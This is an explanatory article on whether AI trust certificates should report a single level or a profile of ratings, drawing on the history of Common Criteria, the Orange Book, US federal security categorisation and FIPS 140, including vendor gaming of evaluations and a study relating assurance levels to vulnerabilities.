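# Should trust in AI systems be certified as a single level or a profile?

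## What a certificate can say: a level, a profile or a pass

In certification, an independent body examines a product, service, organisation or person against stated requirements and issues a statement of the result. Regulators require it for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Elsewhere, sellers apply for it voluntarily because a recognised certificate sets them apart from competitors. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series of posts by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), draws on interviews with experts from such fields. In all of these fields, certification was among the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and testing methods.

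Certification schemes for AI, some in use and some only proposed, now cover models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the companies that develop them. Anyone who designs such a scheme must decide whether the result will be a single grade, several ratings side by side, or a plain pass. That decision determines how much of the assessor's finding reaches a buyer and which improvements the seller gets credit for.

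### Who claims, who checks, who relies and who pays

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that reads X-rays and claims that it works as described. An auditor checks the claim, and a hospital relies on the auditor's verdict. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) uses terms from accounting for these roles. The company is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner and the hospital is the assurance user. An engagement between them also needs a subject that the practitioner can measure, criteria to measure it against, sufficient evidence and a conclusion.

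According to CDEI, the arrangement has to solve an information problem (finding out whether the system deserves trust) and a communication problem (telling people who lack the expertise to check for themselves). The format of a certificate belongs mostly to the communication problem, and a poor format can do harm. A hospital may trust a model whose good overall grade hides poor results on children's X-rays. Another hospital, which treats only adults, may turn the same model down because those results lowered its overall grade.

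In Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compares that scheme with DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, using the documents themselves, published commentary and interviews with 18 experts. It reports the criticism that vendors can look for a laboratory that charges less, checks less closely or finishes sooner. Both schemes therefore have officials who oversee the evaluators. The hospital in the example neither hires the auditor nor sees the evidence, so it depends heavily on the few words or digits on the certificate.

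### Four things behind the word "level"

A grade can describe how dangerous the use of a system is, what protective functions the system has, how well those functions work, or how sure the assessor is of the findings. Older schemes use the word "level" for several of these.

DO-178C has five levels, A to E, with higher levels for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Ferreira and colleagues note that passenger entertainment is at level E, the least critical. The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, run from 1 to 4 and concern how dependable a safety function must be. The evaluation assurance levels (EALs) of Common Criteria run from 1 to 7 and concern how rigorously an evaluator examined the product. A high EAL therefore doesn't indicate how much damage the product could do, and a high DO-178C level means that people may die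 if the software fails, not that the software is good.

The four properties can vary separately. A chatbot that recommends films may have no safety filter, because little can go wrong. A chatbot that advises nurses on drug doses may have a filter that works very well but has been tested only by its developers. Some schemes deliberately tie two of the properties together. In DO-178C, the severity of a possible failure determines how many objectives the vendor must meet and how independent the checking must be, so a single letter indicates both how dangerous a failure could be and how thoroughly the software was examined.

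The fourth property is assurance, which in the strict sense means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets security rules for military and intelligence computers. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) similarly calls assurance the "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds. Assurance is separate from how safe or capable a system is, because an assessor can have much stronger evidence for a modest claim than for an ambitious one.

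### Three formats

A level is one grade on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 4, that stands for the whole assessment. An assurance profile lists several ratings or statements, one for each property or condition, without merging them. A conformity mark indicates that a product met a fixed set of requirements and carries no grade.

The mark is the format closest to the field's official vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms, bases conformity assessment on the "fulfilment of specified requirements" by a product, process, system, person or body. The standard's definition of attestation, which the European data-sharing project Gaia-X reproduces in *Attestation*, comes with a warning that the resulting statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. A mark is informative only to someone who knows what the requirements were, and it doesn't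 distinguish a product that barely passed from one that passed easily.

A certificate can report a level, a profile or a pass, and a scheme can combine them, though debates often treat levels and profiles as the only choices. A scheme can require a pass before awarding any grade, print a level prominently above the separate ratings, or assign a level within each dimension of a profile. It can also set a floor, which is a minimum on one dimension that good results elsewhere cannot offset. For example, a model that leaks patient records fails, however accurate it is. A conformity mark in effect sets a floor for every requirement.

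### The arithmetic of collapsing

Any scheme that measures several things but publishes one grade needs a collapse rule to combine the ratings. For example, an assessor might rate two systems for accuracy, security and privacy on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the best, and give system A (4, 4, 1) and system B (3, 3, 3).

| Collapse rule | System A (4, 4, 1) | System B (3, 3, 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
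| Mean | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | B first |
| Highest rating | 4 | 3 | A first |

The assessor's findings are identical in all three rows, and only the rule differs.

A weighted average has the same problem. If privacy carries a weight of *w* and the other two dimensions share the rest, A scores 4 − 3*w* while B scores 3 whatever the weights. A ranks above B if *w* is less than a third, and below B if it is more. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides which system ranks higher for every buyer, including buyers who put no private data into the system.

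Another weakness of averages is that they treat grades as quantities. A scale from 1 to 4 usually records only order, so 4 is better than 3, but nobody has measured by how much. Relabelling the top grade as 5 raises A's mean to about 3.7 and leaves B's at 3. The lowest and highest ratings depend only on order, so relabelling cannot reverse a comparison based on either.

Each rule also gives developers a different incentive. Under the lowest-rating rule, A's developer gains nothing from further work on accuracy and has a strong reason to fix privacy. Under the highest-rating rule, a developer needs only one strong dimension. Under a mean, a developer can make up for a weakness that is hard to fix by improving a dimension where progress is easier, unless the scheme also sets a minimum rating for each dimension.

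Keeping the ratings separate avoids these choices, but it leaves some profiles that can't be ranked against each other. One profile ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The profile (4, 4, 3) ranks above B, but neither A nor B ranks above the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

Two profiles often can't be ranked, because each is higher on a different dimension. Three dimensions with four grades each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, compared with only four levels on a single scale. Those 64 profiles form 2,016 pairs. One profile ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. On a single dimension, the first grade is no higher than the second in 10 of the 16 ordered pairs of grades, so this holds on all three dimensions for 10 ×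 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered pairs of profiles. Subtracting the 64 that pair a profile with itself leaves 936 pairs in which one profile ranks above the other. The remaining 1,080 pairs, a little over half, can't be ranked.

The lowest-rating rule puts 37 of the 64 profiles at level 1 and only one, (4, 4, 4), at level 4. A level 1 certificate could therefore belong to a system with poor ratings throughout or to one with a single poor rating.

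These counts treat every profile as equally likely, which may not be true of real products. If good developers tend to be good at everything, most profiles will look like (2, 2, 2) or (3, 3, 4), most comparisons will have an outright winner, and a single level will lose little information. Levels also have a practical advantage. A hospital that must buy one system has to rank the candidates somehow, and if it is given only profiles, its purchasing staff must combine the scores themselves. An assessor can do this once, in public and with some expertise, but cannot know each buyer's priorities.

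### A collapse in US federal practice

US federal agencies have worked with a rule of this kind since 2006. Two standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the rule, and both concern danger, the first of the four properties. One, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004), requires agencies to rate how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality (outsiders read the information), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (users cannot access it). Limited harm counts as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm, including loss of life, as high.

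NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three ratings as the level of the whole system. This "high water mark" determines which of three baselines (standard sets of protective measures) the agency starts from. Taking the highest is the cautious choice here because a high rating means the system needs more protection. When a high rating means merit, as it does for systems A and B, the cautious choice is to take the lowest.

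An agency's public website closely resembles NIST's first example, public information on a web server. NIST rates that information as moderate for integrity and availability, and confidentiality does not apply because everyone may read the pages. For a whole system, however, the standard requires a confidentiality rating of at least low, because even a public site contains system information that its operators must protect. The website is therefore rated low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, and the high water mark makes it a moderate-impact system. Its baseline includes measures that protect only confidentiality, such as controls on physical access to output devices, even though the site's purpose is to publish information.

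The rule generally pushes a system's overall grade upward. Three objectives with three grades each give 27 combinations, of which the rule grades one as low, seven as moderate and 19 as high.

NIST justifies the rule by saying the three objectives depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually affects the others eventually. In the website example, a thief who steals the administrator's password has breached confidentiality and can now rewrite the pages or take them down. Where this dependence is strong, separate ratings look more precise than they are.

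NIST does not regard the dependence as complete, though. SP 800-53B, which contains the baselines, lets an agency go back to the three original ratings and downgrade a measure that supports only a low-rated objective. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken protection of the system's security-relevant information. The publication lists ten candidate measures that support only confidentiality, seven that support only integrity and 39 that support only availability. Collapsing the ratings into one level is therefore likely to burden most heavily a system whose information is highly confidential but not urgently needed, because the high water mark brings in emergency power and other continuity measures based on the confidentiality rating.

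For national security systems, CNSS adopts the three ratings of FIPS 199 in CNSSI 1253 but rejects the high water mark of FIPS 200. Each system keeps a three-letter category such as M-M-H, for moderate, moderate and high. If a system holds several kinds of information, each letter reflects the most sensitive kind for that objective, but the ratings are not merged across objectives. A system with the website's ratings would be L-M-M, and its baseline would leave out the controls on output devices, which start at moderate confidentiality.

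CNSS uses three separate ratings because, it says, they match measures to needs more specifically and leave less to adjust afterwards. But the CNSS tables need nine columns for security where NIST's need three, and someone has to decide which objective each measure serves. The two bodies do not always agree on this. NIST lists access control for transmission lines as a confidentiality measure only, while CNSS counts it towards integrity as well. Separate ratings also do not always mean lighter requirements. CNSS assumes that hostile insiders exist, and it requires labels on storage media even at low confidentiality, where NIST's baseline does not. Both bodies present their reasons as engineering judgement and cite no figures on breaches.

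The federal system also combines the formats. An agency begins with a profile of three ratings, reduces it to a single level, and uses that level to select a list of measures. Assessors then mark each measure as satisfied or not.

### Questions for every scheme

The same five questions apply to every certification scheme, whatever its subject.

- What did the scheme grade: the danger of the use, the protective functions, how well they work, or the assessor's confidence?
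- How did it collapse several findings into one, if it did, and were there floors?
- Who chose the scope, meaning the exact product, configuration and operating conditions that the certificate covers? Common Criteria calls the product under examination the target of evaluation, and a vendor who can draw that boundary narrowly can leave the weak parts outside it.
- What did the grade predict? If products with higher grades fail or get hacked as often as the rest, the scale may be measuring paperwork.
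- How did people game it? CNSS plainly expects some to try. Its rules forbid an organisation to alter a system's ratings in order to justify stricter or looser measures, or to drop a measure because it lacks the resources to carry it out.

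## Common Criteria: how the seven levels work and how vendors used them

The public Common Criteria catalogue listed 1,472 certified products in 2020, according to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in a security engineering textbook. Of these, 85 had reached EAL6 or EAL7, the top two of the seven levels. The scale grew out of two older ones, which had different rules for what a grade covered and who paid for the evaluation.

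### The Orange Book and ITSEC

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. It sorted computer systems into classes, from D, for systems that met no higher standard, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3, to A1. Each class set both what a system had to do and how thoroughly evaluators had to examine it. C2 required access rights for individual users and a log of events. B1 added secrecy labels on all data, with rules that users could not override. B2 added a formal model of the security policy and rigorous penetration testing, in which evaluators try to break in. A1 added to B3's requirements a mathematical proof that the specification of the system's security core matched the policy.

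This suited a buyer who mainly wanted to keep classified files away from people without clearance. The class also determined which levels of classified data a system could hold together. A B3 system, for example, could process Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data. But a product with no use for secrecy labels could not earn a rating above C2, however carefully its maker had built it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, carried out Orange Book evaluations at taxpayers' expense from 1985 to 2000. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), an earlier edition of the same chapter, an evaluation could take two or three years, so approved products were usually a generation or two behind what was on sale, and commercial buyers did not want them.

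France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1990. The Orange Book had graded a product's security functions and the rigour of its examination on a single scale. Under ITSEC, the sponsor of an evaluation specified the security functions, and a scale from E1 to E6 graded only the rigour of the examination. ITSEC also shifted the cost of evaluation from the taxpayer to the vendor, who hired a commercial laboratory for all but the highest levels. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation", because it gave vendors a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory.

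The American, Canadian and European governments merged their schemes into Common Criteria, doing most of the work in 1994 and 1995. They kept ITSEC's separate scale for rigour and its rule that the vendor pays for the evaluation. Protection profiles, which anyone may write, set standard functions for a type of product, as the Orange Book had done. The NSA wrote one profile to replace the Orange Book's class C2 and another to replace B1.

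### From security target to certificate

From July 2002, a company that wanted to sell a firewall to the US military needed a certificate, because federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems. The company started by writing a security target, which described the product, the conditions in which customers would use it, and the claims the laboratory should check. This document also defined the target of evaluation. According to Cisco's *Common Criteria* (2011), an industry discussion paper, the target can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together.

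The security target lists functional requirements and assurance requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product does, and the company picks them from a catalogue of coded entries, such as FAU for audit logs and FDP for user data protection. Assurance requirements describe the evidence an evaluator must see that those functions work. The standard offers seven ready-made packages of assurance requirements, called EALs. A company can also take both kinds of requirements from a protection profile.

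GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the remaining steps as they worked in the United States. The company chose one of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiated a price. Companies took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. If the laboratory found a flaw, the company could fix it or take the affected feature out of the evaluation.

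The laboratory sent its results to the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which issued the certificate. NSA and NIST had founded NIAP in 1997, and NSA was running it by then. Officials called validators reviewed the laboratory's work as it progressed, and NIAP then published a report and added the product to a public list. Other members of a recognition arrangement, 22 countries in 2006, accepted the certificate without repeating the work, but only up to EAL4. Above EAL4, NSA had to do the extra testing itself.

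### The ratings beneath the number

GAO summarises the seven levels by what the evaluator examines. EAL1 covers functions and EAL2 adds structure. EAL3 and EAL4 cover the developer's methods, and EAL4 also covers the design. EAL5 to EAL7 require increasingly formal treatment of the design, which becomes mathematical at EAL7.

Each level is a fixed set of ratings. The standard divides evidence into families, such as test coverage or delivery procedures, and numbers the steps within each family. The table shows the ratings for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 in version 2 of the standard, the version that applied to Windows 2000. A dash means the level requires nothing from that family.

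| Area | Family | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Automation | – | – | 1 |
| | Capabilities | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Scope | – | 1 | 2 |
| Delivery and operation | Delivery | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Installation and start-up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Development | Functional specification | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | High-level design | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Low-level design | – | – | 1 |
| | Implementation (source code) | – | – | 1 |
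| | Security policy model | – | – | 1 |
| | Agreement between design documents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guidance | Administrator guide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | User guide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life cycle | Security of the development site | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Life-cycle model | – | – | 1 |
| | Tools and techniques | – | – | 1 |
| Tests | Coverage | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Depth | – | 1 | 1 |
| | Developer's functional tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
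| | Independent testing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerability assessment | Misleading guidance | – | 1 | 2 |
| | Strength of functions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Vulnerability analysis | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An EAL4 certificate therefore stands for an assurance profile of 23 ratings. Reducing the profile to a single level is close to taking the lowest rating, because a product earns a level only if it meets every rating that level requires. A developer who met everything in the EAL4 column except vulnerability analysis, where they reached only step 1, would get EAL3.

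The rule loses less information than the lowest-rating rule usually does, because the bundles are public. Anyone who sees "EAL4" can look up the minimum for all 23 families. The number leaves out anything the developer did beyond the minimum, as well as the product's entire list of security functions. A firewall and a printer can both be at EAL4 and have almost no security functions in common.

The table also shows what changes when a vendor moves from EAL2 to EAL4. Ten families are new, six have a higher rating and seven stay the same. Independent testing is among the seven. At EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4, the laboratory tests a sample of the security functions and repeats some of the developer's own tests. Much of the extra effort goes into design documents and into checking how the developer manages files, tools and changes.

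Vendors who do more than a level requires can add individual ratings to it and mark the additions with a plus sign. NIAP's *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, an official list from January 2009, includes an Alcatel-Lucent firewall under evaluation for EAL4 with one addition, from the family that covers how a developer handles flaws reported after sale. None of the seven levels includes that family, so a vendor could reach even EAL7 without showing an evaluator any procedure for fixing bugs. The vendor of another product on the list sought EAL2 with two additions. Anyone who reads only "EAL2+" or "EAL4+" can't tell which additions a vendor made.

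### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Microsoft announced on 29 October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported that the company "heavily touted" it. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one patch. The laboratory had checked the system against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), with some additions by Microsoft.

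NSA had derived that profile from the Orange Book's class C2, which dates from 1985, and its assumptions fit a locked office of that period. It assumes that users cooperate, that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, that the computers are in rooms with controlled access, and that any other system they communicate with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. The profile protects against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, and NSA writes that it is not meant to stop determined, well-funded attackers. It contains no requirements specific to networks.

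Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist working on a secure operating system called EROS, attacked the certificate in an essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. *Security Evaluation*, a page of university course notes from METU OpenCourseWare, reproduces his two objections. The first was that the profile's assumptions amount, in plain English, to "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email", and don't install software from anyone you can't trust completely. Few owners of Windows 2000 used it that way. The second was that EAL4 is based on paperwork about the development process and doesn't measure the quality of the software, since evaluators inspect essentially none of the code.

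The objection to the profile is hard to answer because NSA's own text supports it, but the objection to the level is weaker. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) points out that EAL4 does require evaluators to examine a sample of the source code, and to enlarge the sample if they find cause for concern. The standard also requires them to judge whether the design is sound, visit the development site and search for vulnerabilities themselves.

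But the standard leaves the size of the sample to the evaluator. Jarvis himself quotes an estimate that Windows 2000 had about 60 million lines of code, so Shapiro could have been roughly right about the share that anyone read. At EAL4, the search for vulnerabilities also only has to show that the product resists attackers with low attack potential, the standard's term for people with little skill, time or equipment.

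Shapiro was more positive about EAL4 in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list. The profile requires only EAL3, and Hughes (2002) asked how Microsoft had got from EAL3 to EAL4 and whether the difference mattered. Shapiro (2002) guessed that Microsoft had added just enough to the profile to make the higher level possible. He called the gap between the levels "significant and meaningful". At EAL3 a developer basically has to show that it has a systematic quality process and follows it, whereas at EAL4 evaluators read the design documents and check them against the requirements. He also complained of "grade inflation" in the official vocabulary and advised readers to take "moderate" to mean low. In a later message he argued that the process also needed quantitative tests.

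Jarvis agreed that neither the EAL nor the profile means anything to buyers who haven't checked that the security target covers what they need. The EAL was short enough to fit in a headline, but the assumptions that made the Windows certificate nearly irrelevant to an internet-connected PC were published in a technical document of several dozen pages.

### Choosing what the laboratory examines

The Windows case involved an old profile that NSA had written, but vendors could also narrow evaluations themselves. In their security targets, they could draw "very specific boundaries" around the evaluated part of a product, as Cisco admits, and this confused customers. Anderson describes evaluations of Windows and Linux that covered a workstation with no network connection and no removable media. Such a certificate confirms that the login and file permissions work. Some vendors had the start-up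 code evaluated and left out most of the operating system. The practice is older than Common Criteria, since Windows NT got its C2 rating under the Orange Book as a workstation without disks.

GAO reported that vendors could withdraw a feature during an evaluation. A vendor whose product failed on one function could therefore remove that function from the target of evaluation and keep the same EAL. Only someone who compared the security target with the full product would notice the omission.

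Protection profiles varied just as much. Anderson compares three that all specify EAL4+. A 1999 profile for cash machines left out any security policy and missed many problems that were already well known. A profile for smartcards concentrated on keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not depend on knowing it. The third, from the German government, covered cards for doctors and nurses. It described the possible attacks in detail and matched a protection to each. These differences matter far more to a buyer than one step up or down the EAL scale.

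The clearest example of a narrow scope comes from FIPS 140, a neighbouring scheme that NIST launched in 1994 to grade cryptographic equipment from level 1 to level 4. Here too the vendor pays an independent laboratory and a government body issues the certificate. The first product to reach level 4 was the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant processor that banks used to guard their encryption keys. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain in *How Certification Systems Fail* that the evaluation covered the hardware and its core software, but not the IBM program that banks ran on the device. That program was supposed to prevent any single employee from obtaining the most sensitive keys, but in 2001 researchers found a design flaw in it that let one person obtain them without disturbing the hardware's defences.

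The problem was that banks needed the whole system to keep keys secret, and nobody had certified all of it. Nothing in this story shows that level 4 was the wrong grade for the hardware. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that most of IBM's customers did not know the certificate covered only the hardware, and that IBM did little to tell them.

The steps of the FIPS 140 scale were also uneven. Anderson reports that level 3 was easy to obtain and that some level 3 devices were not hard to break, while level 4 was so demanding that only a few products reached it. Many vendors therefore aimed for what the industry informally called "level 3.5". The standard has no such grade, so companies got no official credit for building well beyond level 3, and some turned to Common Criteria for customers outside the United States.

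Once a vendor had its certificates, it could advertise them without the details. After the attacks of September 2001, Oracle promoted its database products as "Unbreakable" and claimed that each of its fourteen security evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment. People soon found ways to break the products, but Anderson and Fuloria report that senior staff at Oracle still considered the campaign a huge sales success. Anderson could recall no other large firm that had used evaluations prominently in its general marketing. Outside government and a few specialised markets, the EAL may therefore have misled fewer buyers than its critics feared.

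### Choosing the laboratory

In 2007 Shapiro told GCN, a magazine for government technology staff, that vendors bargained with laboratories over the evaluation and went "walking down the street" to another if one refused their terms. He insisted that vendors actually did this. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said in the same article that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Vendors benefit from using an easier laboratory abroad because member countries recognise each other's certificates, so one from the most lenient member counts as much as one from the strictest.

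According to Anderson, Germany is almost impossibly strict, the Netherlands is in the middle, and Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. He says an evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. These are an experienced outsider's impressions, and he says insiders can't discuss the matter publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. If he is right, an EAL4 evaluation involves more work in some countries than in others, even though the bundle of 23 ratings is the same.

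The main safeguard is that governments license the laboratories and can revoke the licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even when flaws later turned up in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business.

Anderson describes how France used the system to win acceptance for its design for digital tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany opposed the design as insecure. France wrote an undemanding protection profile and sent it to a British laboratory that knew nothing about smartcards and did not know its own government objected. After the laboratory approved the profile, Britain had to accept the design or publicly question one of its own licensed laboratories, and it accepted.

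A government that pays for an evaluation may also want a particular answer. Anderson describes a trial of encryption software for the British health service in which a £3,000 Danish product worked, while a £100,000 British product that let the authorities recover the keys produced nothing usable. He says that the intelligence agency GCHQ favoured products with key recovery, and that a licensed laboratory reported the opposite result. Anderson is a severe critic, and he concedes that people call him in only when something has gone wrong, so his cases don't show how often evaluations fail.

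The best-known British case concerns PIN entry devices, the terminals on which shoppers type their bank card PINs. Vendors made it look as if these devices had Common Criteria certificates, but they had none. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson reported in 2008 that an attacker could cheaply and easily tamper with the two most common models and collect PINs and card details. The protection profile for these terminals required that tampering with a single one cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues write that criminals were carrying out similar attacks on one terminal even before the 2008 paper came out.

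Vendors advertised the terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated them for the British banks' trade association, APACS, but the association kept the report and the laboratory's name secret, and nobody submitted the results to a government body for certification. When the researchers complained, GCHQ, which regulated the British laboratories, said the evaluation was not its problem because no one had registered it. Visa, which had approved the terminals under its own rules, refused to withdraw its approval. Suppliers could still call the terminals "evaluated" as long as they did not call them "certified".

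The terminals had been evaluated but not certified, so this was not a failure of a certificate. They had skipped the step that most restrains a laboratory, which is review by officials who know its name and can act against it. The failure was in protecting the label. A shopkeeper who reads "Common Criteria evaluated" has no reason to suspect that it means something different from "Common Criteria certified".

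### What a level cost

Vendors who shop for a laboratory often want to save time as much as money. In *Common Criteria*, Shostack quotes figures that a defender of the scheme had obtained from laboratories. EAL2 cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while EAL4 cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Shostack was not impressed, and offered to run a standard error check on anyone's code for $50,000 and award an "Adam seal of approval".

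Vendors complained about the delays. Daniel Kent of Cisco said in FCW's *GAO* (2006) that certification and accreditation should take no more than six months but commonly took 10 to 18, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. GAO found that vendors counted from when they decided to seek a certificate until they received it, whereas laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing. The laboratories' count left out the months of writing documents before the contract and the wait for validators after testing.

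Some evaluations were slow. AquaLogic Interaction Collaboration 4.2, a collaboration program on NIAP's list, entered evaluation at EAL2 in June 2005. Its estimated completion date slipped from July to August 2008, and it was still on the list in January 2009. Windows 7 formally entered evaluation in November 2009, soon after it went on sale, and Microsoft announced its certificate in April 2011.

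The certifying body, NIAP, was also a bottleneck. According to GAO, the number of products in evaluation in the United States rose from around 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006. NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 financial year, and a replacement needed one to two years of training. By September 2006, NIAP was planning to run on much less money and to charge fees for validation.

Of the 18 federal agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten said the versions on the evaluated list were not the latest, and seven could not find the products they needed on it. A certificate applies to one exact version, so even a minor change could require expensive recertification unless the vendor joined a programme that checked only the changes. Buyers could therefore have to choose between a certified version with known security holes and a patched version without a certificate.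 Anderson links this choice to the first major distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many hijacked computers flooded a target with traffic. The attack used hospital PCs that the approval rules had kept on an obsolete configuration.

Laboratories blamed the vendors for some of the delay. Helmut Kurth of atsec, a firm that performs evaluations, told FCW that testing could take as little as two to four weeks if vendors and laboratories worked in parallel with development. But a year later, NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, told GCN that her organisation did not want to evaluate products still in development.

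The cost was hardest on small companies. Gartner analyst John Pescatore told FCW that large vendors could afford millions for evaluations, but that firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million had trouble paying. The problem seems to have grown since. Anderson estimated in 2020 that a start-up with a new cryptographic device would have to spend several million euros and several years, and he described Common Criteria as a moat around established suppliers.

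### "It never claimed to measure security"

Defenders of the scheme answer much of this by pointing out that an EAL grades how rigorously a product was examined, not how secure it is, and the official documents are clear about that. The CNSS, whose policy made evaluation compulsory for national security systems, warned that a product's presence on the list means that it met the claims in its security target, and does not by itself mean that it is secure. Shapiro, the scheme's best-known critic, accepted the same description of an EAL. Jarvis argued that people who compare products by EAL alone have only themselves to blame, and that the levels simply let a developer choose how much time and money to commit.

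This is correct as a definition, and it refutes some criticism. Paller was wrong to tell GCN that evaluators test only the paperwork, since every level includes independent tests of the product. A security hole in Windows 2000 also doesn't prove that the laboratory that evaluated it did poor work.

It is less convincing as a defence of the published grade. If the number means little until the buyer has read the security target and the protection profile, it hasn't solved the communication problem that certificates exist to solve, although procurement rules and advertisements treated it as if it had. Shapiro's complaint about grade inflation applies here too, because a reader told that EAL4 gives "moderate to high" assurance will naturally take that as praise for the product.

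A better defence is that the process improved products, however the public interpreted the grade. Richard Smith, who had worked on evaluations at the security firm Secure Computing, said in *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) that such schemes produce more secure products, but that it was an open question whether they were worth the price. Fifteen of the 18 agencies told GAO that they had seen benefits, and officials at six of the seven vendors it visited said that evaluation had a good influence on how they developed software. NIAP officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found documentation errors in all 90 products it had examined.

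These are the opinions of people inside the scheme, many of whom depended on it, and GAO could not check them against data. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found and the fixes that followed, but confidentiality agreements with vendors had kept NIAP from collecting them. GAO recommended that NIAP consider gathering and publishing summary figures. The Department of Defense agreed and said it had begun collecting some statistics by informally asking the laboratories.

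## Common Criteria: whether higher levels meant safer products, and what replaced them

Outsiders later used public documents to look for the evidence on product security that GAO had found missing. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and looked for known vulnerabilities in the products. Earlier work had mostly examined single cases, or only products at EAL4 and above.

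### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

The team used the National Vulnerability Database, in which NIST lists publicly known flaws, scores their severity and records the products and versions they affect. Software compared the name of each certified product with the product records in the database. It accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. The team counted every flaw listed for a matching record against the certificate.

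Two of the authors checked 100 randomly chosen certificates for which the software had found a match. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81 of the 100 certificates had no wrong matches. They had tuned the software to avoid false matches even if that meant missing real ones, so the totals are probably too low.

The software found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones (7%). It could match only 684 certificates to any product record, so these percentages are not failure rates. They count the other 4,672 certificates as having no vulnerabilities, although the software could not have found any. Of the 684 matched certificates, 362 (53%) had a vulnerability. That figure is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product often gets a record in the database only when someone reports a flaw in it.

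About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, so an evaluator could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public. Vendors may have patched some of those before the evaluation, but the certification documents don't list the patches a product includes. One vendor didn't fix three already public flaws until three years after certification. The most common kinds of flaw, led by buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

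### The level and its components

Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products with higher ratings had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation to test this for the EAL and nine of the component ratings beneath it. The measure compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 would mean that products with higher ratings always had fewer (or milder) vulnerabilities and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

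| Rating | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management: scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management: capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
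| Security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Handling of flaws after sale | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The EAL had practically no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities and a moderate correlation with their severity (−0.28). The level therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity. A buyer who paid extra for a higher EAL could expect somewhat less severe vulnerabilities, but not fewer.

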